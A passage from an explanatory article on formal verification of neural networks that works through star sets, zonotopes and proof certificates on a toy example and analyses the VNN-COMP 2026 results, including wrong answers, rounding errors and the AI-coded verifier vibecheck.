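The averages cover only queries that all three solved. Across four benchmarks, Carcara finished checking 514 proofs from the non-parallel version and fully accepted 510 of them, or 99.2%. The paper also gives a figure of more than 99.9%, which doesn't match its table. Carcara did not complete a check for another 54 unsat answers. In one case Picid wrongly answered unsat, but gaps in its proof marked the part of the search where the error could be.

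Isac and colleagues did not compare Picid with verifiers that produce no proofs, so it is hard to tell how much producing proofs slows it down. The 2026 competition used nearly the same ACAS Xu problems, with an average time limit of just under two minutes. Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT solved all 186 on a GPU machine, and nnenum solved 183 without a GPU. Picid's parallel version solved 154 of its 180 problems, and producing a proof took longer than that limit on average, even before the proof was checked. Hardware and time limits differed, but the gap in speed is probably large.

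Producing proofs also restricts what a tool can do. According to Isac, Marabou can't produce them in its parallel mode. Picid's proofs don't cover the simplifications it makes before the search starts. NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but its checker has to call an optimisation solver repeatedly. Isac and colleagues expect NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid but to produce far less detailed proofs.

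### Following sets through the network

NNV and nnenum start from the whole input region and compute what each layer does to it. They describe the region as a star set, which Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define as all points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is the centre, the v's are directions, and Pα ≤ q is a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α. For the example's input, the centre is 0, the only direction is 1, and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so x = α.

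A linear layer is easy to handle exactly. The tool applies the layer's weights and bias to the centre, applies only the weights to the directions, and leaves the constraints unchanged. The inputs to the three ReLUs form a star with centre (0, 0, 1/2) and direction (1, −1, 1). In this star, all three values still depend on the same α.

An unstable ReLU cuts the star in two. In one part, the tool adds the constraint that the neuron's input is at least 0 and changes nothing else. In the other, it adds the opposite constraint and sets that coordinate to 0. The first neuron cuts the example at α = 0. The second neuron is then stable on both sides, and the third cuts the left part again at α = −1/2. That leaves the same three pieces as the hand calculation in the first section:

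| Piece | ReLU outputs | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ α ≤ −1/2 | (0, −α, 0) | −α | 1/2 to 1 |
| −1/2 ≤ α ≤ 0 | (0, −α, α + 1/2) | −2α − 1/2 | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | (α, 0, α + 1/2) | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The exact output range is therefore [−1/2, 1], so y > −0.6 holds. This method also gives every counterexample when a property is false. For example, the inputs that violate y > −0.4 are all of the third piece and the part of the second with α ≥ −0.05. Together they cover every x from −0.05 to 1.

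The number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron, and the tool usually has to solve linear programs to find which neurons are unstable in each piece. The tool can instead keep one star and overapproximate. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a new coefficient for the output and confines it to the triangle bounded by 0, the neuron's input and the upper line from the previous section. On the example, one such star gives y ≥ −0.75, the same inconclusive bound as α-CROWN.

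Bak's nnenum combines the two approaches. It tries quick overapproximations first and uses exact splits only where those fail, so it can avoid many splits and still be complete. In the example, it could split the first neuron and overapproximate the rest. The lower bound would be −1/2 on both sides of the split, which proves the property with two pieces instead of three. The tool runs on ordinary processors and handles only ReLU networks. For the 2026 competition, its team reduced its memory use for convolutional layers and added some support for residual connections, which carry values past one or more layers.

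In the competition, NNV works through a similar sequence, starting with a search for counterexamples and ending with exact analysis. Tumlin and colleagues compared the exact and approximate methods on 20 instances of one ACAS Xu property, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The exact method is complete, so it would settle every instance given enough time, but within the limit it proved 8, refuted 3 and timed out on 9. The approximate method proved 10, refuted 3 and left 7 undecided, in 0.7 seconds on average.

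### What else NNV can verify

NNV also handles closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a physical process and its outputs affect its later inputs. NNV passes a set of possible states through the controller to get a set of actions, uses a model of the process to compute the states that could follow, and repeats. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem from a separate competition for such systems. A car on adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly slows down, and the tool must show that they stay a safe distance apart for five seconds. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the analysis goes through the network 50 times, and any overapproximation in one step carries over into the next. NNV took part in earlier editions but not in 2026, when the entrants included CORA and CROWN-Reach, an extension of alpha-beta-CROWN.

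The NNV3 release extends star sets to several new kinds of problem. GraphStar covers graph neural networks, such as those that predict voltages in a power grid, and VolumeStar covers video and 3D medical images. On a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV proved robustness for 7 of 10 clips. ModelStar allows uncertainty in the network's weights, for example from rounding them to save memory. When the weights of one layer could vary by about as much as 8-bit rounding would change them, NNV proved that 69 of 100 digit images would still be classified correctly, while an earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 can also check fairness. For two networks that predict income, it proved for 87% and 89% of people that changing only a sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. These figures fell to 27% and 22% when the other attributes could also vary by up to 0.1. The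 tests were small, and Tumlin and colleagues present most of them as feasibility demonstrations.

The VeriVITAL research group's website for NNV lists vision transformers among the supported architectures, but Tumlin and colleagues write that NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central operation in a transformer.

For networks too large for these methods, NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for estimating how large a model's errors are likely to be. NNV trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures its errors on random inputs, and enlarges its output set to allow for them. In a test on an object detector, NNV used 9,230 random inputs for each property and took about two minutes. The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, the set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution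 as the random inputs.

This guarantee is much weaker than a proof. Suppose the example network had a narrow dip below −0.6 that covered 0.05% of the inputs. The tool could return unsat despite the dip, and its guarantee would still hold. An attacker would look for such a dip. NNV's team lists this mode among its methods for the 2026 competition, so an unsat answer from NNV there was not necessarily a proof.

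The group's newer tool, n2v, implements star sets, zonotopes and the conformal mode in Python and works directly with PyTorch, a library many developers use to build networks. It should be easier to adopt than NNV because it needs no MATLAB licence. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 it solved 118 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, while NNV solved 177.

### Zonotopes and PyRAT

PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Each operation has to return a set that contains every possible result, so the final set contains every possible output. PyRAT mostly uses zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre plus terms whose coefficients range independently over [−1, 1]. Linear layers are as easy to handle as with star sets, and finding the lowest value takes no linear programming because PyRAT can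 subtract the largest absolute value of each term from the centre.

To pass an unstable ReLU through a zonotope, a standard method encloses its graph between two parallel lines. The upper one is the same as CROWN's, and a new coefficient covers the gap between them. With x = e₀, the example gives:

ReLU(x): 1/4 + e₀/2 + e₁/4

ReLU(−x): 1/4 − e₀/2 + e₂/4

ReLU(x + 1/2): 9/16 + 3e₀/4 + 3e₃/16

Combining them gives

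y = −1/16 − 3e₀/4 + e₁/4 + e₂/4 − 3e₃/16

The lowest value is −1/16 − 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 − 3/16 = −1.5, no better than interval arithmetic. The zonotope can't represent the fact that e₁ and e₂ depend on x.

Splitting the input at 0 solves this. As before, y is exactly −1/2 for x ≥ 0, and only the third neuron is unstable for x ≤ 0. There, substituting x = −1/2 + e₀/2 gives y = 3/8 − 3e₀/4 − e₃/8, whose lowest value is also −1/2. PyRAT splits inputs like this on small problems, but on larger ReLU networks it splits neurons instead and uses a GPU.

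CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also pushes zonotopes through the network on a GPU and uses the property to narrow down which inputs could be unsafe.

PyRAT's developers pay particular attention to rounding errors, which could make a false property look proved by pushing a bound slightly too high. The usual remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, so that errors can only widen the bounds. The developers claim floating-point soundness only for CPU runs. PyRAT's 2026 competition entry ran on a GPU machine, so some of its answers there may have lacked this protection. PyRAT's approach avoids the large proof files that come with Marabou's certificates, but users have to trust that PyRAT has no bugs.

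For 2026, PyRAT's team added support for the new VNN-LIB 2.0 queries that involve several networks. A separate output range for each network isn't enough to answer these queries. For example, the monotonicity query from the first section has inputs x ≤ u and outputs y and v. If both inputs lie between −1 and −1/2, both outputs range from 1/2 to 1, which doesn't rule out y < v. But for these inputs y = −x and v = −u, so y − v = u − x, which is never negative. PyRAT tracks such connections between inputs and networks with what its team calls relational zonotopic domains.

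## How do the tools compare, how far do they scale, and how often are they wrong?

Alpha-beta-CROWN has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021, when it received the award for the highest score (VNN-COMP, 2021). In 2026 a new tool called vibecheck nearly beat it. The table shows the regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues, where the maximum score was 2,400 (24 benchmarks worth 100 points each). The last column comes from the 2025 competition, in which seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

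| Tool | Score | Share of maximum | Solved, of 3,373 | Wrong answers | Share of maximum in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 98% | 3,164 | 1 | 98% |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 95% | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 76% | 2,679 | 0 | 77% |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 72% | 2,637 | 94 | 89% |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 48% | 1,991 | 0 | 50% |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 44% | 1,776 | 1 | 62% |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 42% | 2,048 | 0 | – |
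| n2v | 984.5 | 41% | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 28% | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 27% | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 20% | 1,378 | 58 | 46% |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 19% | 559 | 2 | 37% |
| Agate | 0 | 0% | 254 | 955 | – |

Marabou did not compete in either year, so it has no current ranking. On the extended track, alpha-beta-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

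### A verifier built in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook built the verifier vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the code under their direction. Vibecheck combines most of the methods in the previous two sections, including zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 98% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN and more than twice as many as nnenum, Bak's older tool.

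So writing a strong verifier no longer takes a team several years. But other researchers had already published most of the methods, the competition supplied thousands of test problems, and Bak has worked on verifiers for years, so we can't infer much from the result about what someone new to the field could build. Vibecheck also fell behind on some of the harder benchmarks. For instance, it solved 111 of the 200 vision transformer problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN solved 123.

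The competition results are good evidence that vibecheck's code is reliable. It gave 1,947 unsat answers that were scored as correct, no tool found a counterexample to any of its proofs, and it did well on the two benchmarks designed to expose wrong answers, described below. A rare bug could still have gone unnoticed, especially since the developers could test the tool on many of the benchmarks beforehand. Because AI wrote the code, it is also possible that nobody has read all of it closely. Proof certificates like Marabou's would make the code's reliability matter much less, but the competition doesn't require them.

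### How many of the problems are easy

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy. SuperSimple solved 46% of the instances using only an attack and α-CROWN's bounds, without a GPU.

Most of those were false properties. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as alpha-beta-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. The more sophisticated methods therefore matter mainly for proofs. On malbeware, a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so it is no longer much use for judging which verifier is best.

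Alpha-beta-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved. Of these, 190 came from just five benchmarks, all of them image classifiers.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each, but alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties.

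One reason is the size of the input region. Some VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable, while the transformer properties let every input value change by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, even though the alpha-beta-CROWN team had simplified the ones used here. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tools had 20 minutes per VGG16 instance on average but 100 seconds per transformer instance, and the team had removed the easiest transformer problems.

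Small networks can also be hard to verify. The network in LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a quadrotor controller, has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. Alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck proved all 68 of its true properties, and no other tool proved any. These properties cover a large part of the system's possible states rather than just the inputs close to a single image.

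The number of unstable neurons matters even when the function stays the same. Suppose z always lies between 1 and 2. Then ReLU(z) is simply z, and the neuron is stable. The expression

ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z) + 1.5

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter uses this general idea to make benchmarks harder. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes.

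Training also has a large effect. Certified training adjusts a network so that verifiers can compute tighter bounds for it. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. In the table, proved accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness.

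| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

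In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out, and these timeouts took about 35 days of computing time. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.33%, for the wide CIFAR-10 network with ε = 2/255. Far fewer properties timed out with ε = 8/255, even though the regions are much larger. This is probably because training for a larger ε makes a network easier to bound, though considerably less accurate.

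The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. For ε = 2/255, the results don't establish whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The wide network has the lower proved accuracy, but if all its timed-out properties were true, its figure would be about 75%, higher than the standard network could reach.

Current language models are far larger than these networks. One with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG16 and 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers. The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots, but its networks have only about 4,000 parameters. They classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers don't check that model.

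### Rounding errors

For x from 0 to 1, the example network outputs exactly −1/2, so the property y ≥ −0.5 is true. But a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers outputs −0.50000006 at x = 0.7, because it rounds x + 1/2 slightly upwards before subtracting it. A computer that kept more digits for the intermediate results would get −0.5 from the same input, so whether x = 0.7 is a counterexample depends on the hardware.

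The organisers first noticed such cases in 2025, so Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings. The first allowed no tolerance when the organisers checked whether a counterexample violated the property, and the second allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, more counterexamples were valid, so more unsat answers counted as wrong. NNV went from no wrong answers to 19, and its score fell from 796.4 to 697.3. Nnenum still had none and stayed at about 740, so it overtook NNV for fifth place. SobolBox, which doesn't prove its unsat answers, went from 55 wrong answers to 437. Some of the 19 NNV answers counted as wrong may have been correct proofs of properties that hold by a tiny margin.

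Tolerances on the input region cause a similar problem. The example network never outputs more than 1 inside the region, but a tool allowed to go slightly outside it could submit x = −1.000001 and get an output of 1.000001. The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the input.

Because the rules still allow some tolerance on the output, two opposite answers can both earn points. This seems to have happened on at least one of the 50 instances in the extended track's adaptive cruise control benchmark, where alpha-beta-CROWN got credit for proving 34 and vibecheck for refuting 17, a total of 51. The new rules also don't fully protect correct proofs. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program rounds its results too, so it could confirm a counterexample like x = 0.7 above.

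A more direct solution is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 912 problems written in C and uses it to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. Its largest networks have 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG16.

### What the wrong answers mean

The competition counts both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, but only false proofs make a verifier unsound. Agate, an early version of a tool by David Shriver, had 955 wrong answers, most of them probably because a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid.

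Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 were on the safeNLP benchmark. NeuralSAT proved all but 28 of the benchmark's 418 true properties, so at least 58 of those 86 wrong answers concerned false properties. It either declared these properties true or found violations but submitted invalid counterexamples. The second seems more likely, because even SuperSimple's basic attack found counterexamples to all 662 of the benchmark's false properties.

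The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, although it had only 5 wrong answers in 2025, or 17 with the tolerance. If the same version did run in both years, the stricter check on counterexamples may explain much of the increase. But someone may have forgotten to update the entry.

The other eight wrong answers were on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, and at least seven of them concerned false properties. These errors are more worrying, because a tool that misses a planted counterexample may well report the property as proved. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on both benchmarks. If it had timed out on the 94 instances it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

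Nnenum had 54 wrong answers on safeNLP, two on malbeware, and one each on ACAS Xu and cersyve. The ACAS Xu error was on a false property, but the count doesn't show whether nnenum gave a false proof or a bad counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only wrong answer was on SoundnessBench, its own team's benchmark.

SAT ReLU also tests correctness, using 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated the formulas and turned each into a network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Each network has a second output that rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Four tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly. CORA got one satisfiable formula wrong, and SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

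The 2026 scoring did not use these known answers directly, and most other benchmarks have none. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, got credit for proving all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. There are reasons to doubt this result. ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR100, where alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, and it was wrong on seven of the eight false properties in a benchmark about distorted handwritten digits. The transformer benchmark's creators also removed the cases where an attack succeeded, which left few false properties, if any, so a tool that always answered unsat could get a full score.

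### How much the ranking depends on the rules

Since all benchmarks have the same weight, a tool's score depends heavily on how many it can run. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, entered only 11 benchmarks and came seventh. On those 11 it scored 1,000 points, slightly more than PyRAT's 995. PyRAT finished well ahead overall because it supports many more kinds of network.

A small difference on one benchmark can also have a large effect on the final ranking. On the traffic sign benchmark, no tool proved any properties, but alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and vibecheck found 22. That difference of 14 accounts for 39 of the 65 points separating the two tools overall.

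Without the seven benchmarks that alpha-beta-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed, the top four tools would finish in the same order, with alpha-beta-CROWN first. It had the best score on each of the other 17 benchmarks, sometimes tied with other tools.

Tuning is harder to correct for. Teams can choose different settings for each benchmark, and NNV also changes its method. In the comparison by NeuralSAT's developers, alpha-beta-CROWN solved far fewer problems with its default settings. The ranking therefore shows how well each tool can perform when its own developers set it up, and someone using it on a new network may get worse results. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

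A lower-ranked tool can solve problems that a higher-ranked one can't. One extended benchmark tests whether two ACAS Xu networks behave almost identically. PyRAT proved 40 of the 50 properties and refuted none, while vibecheck proved 34 and refuted four, so together they solved at least 44. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50, but on TinyImageNet vibecheck found one more counterexample than alpha-beta-CROWN did.
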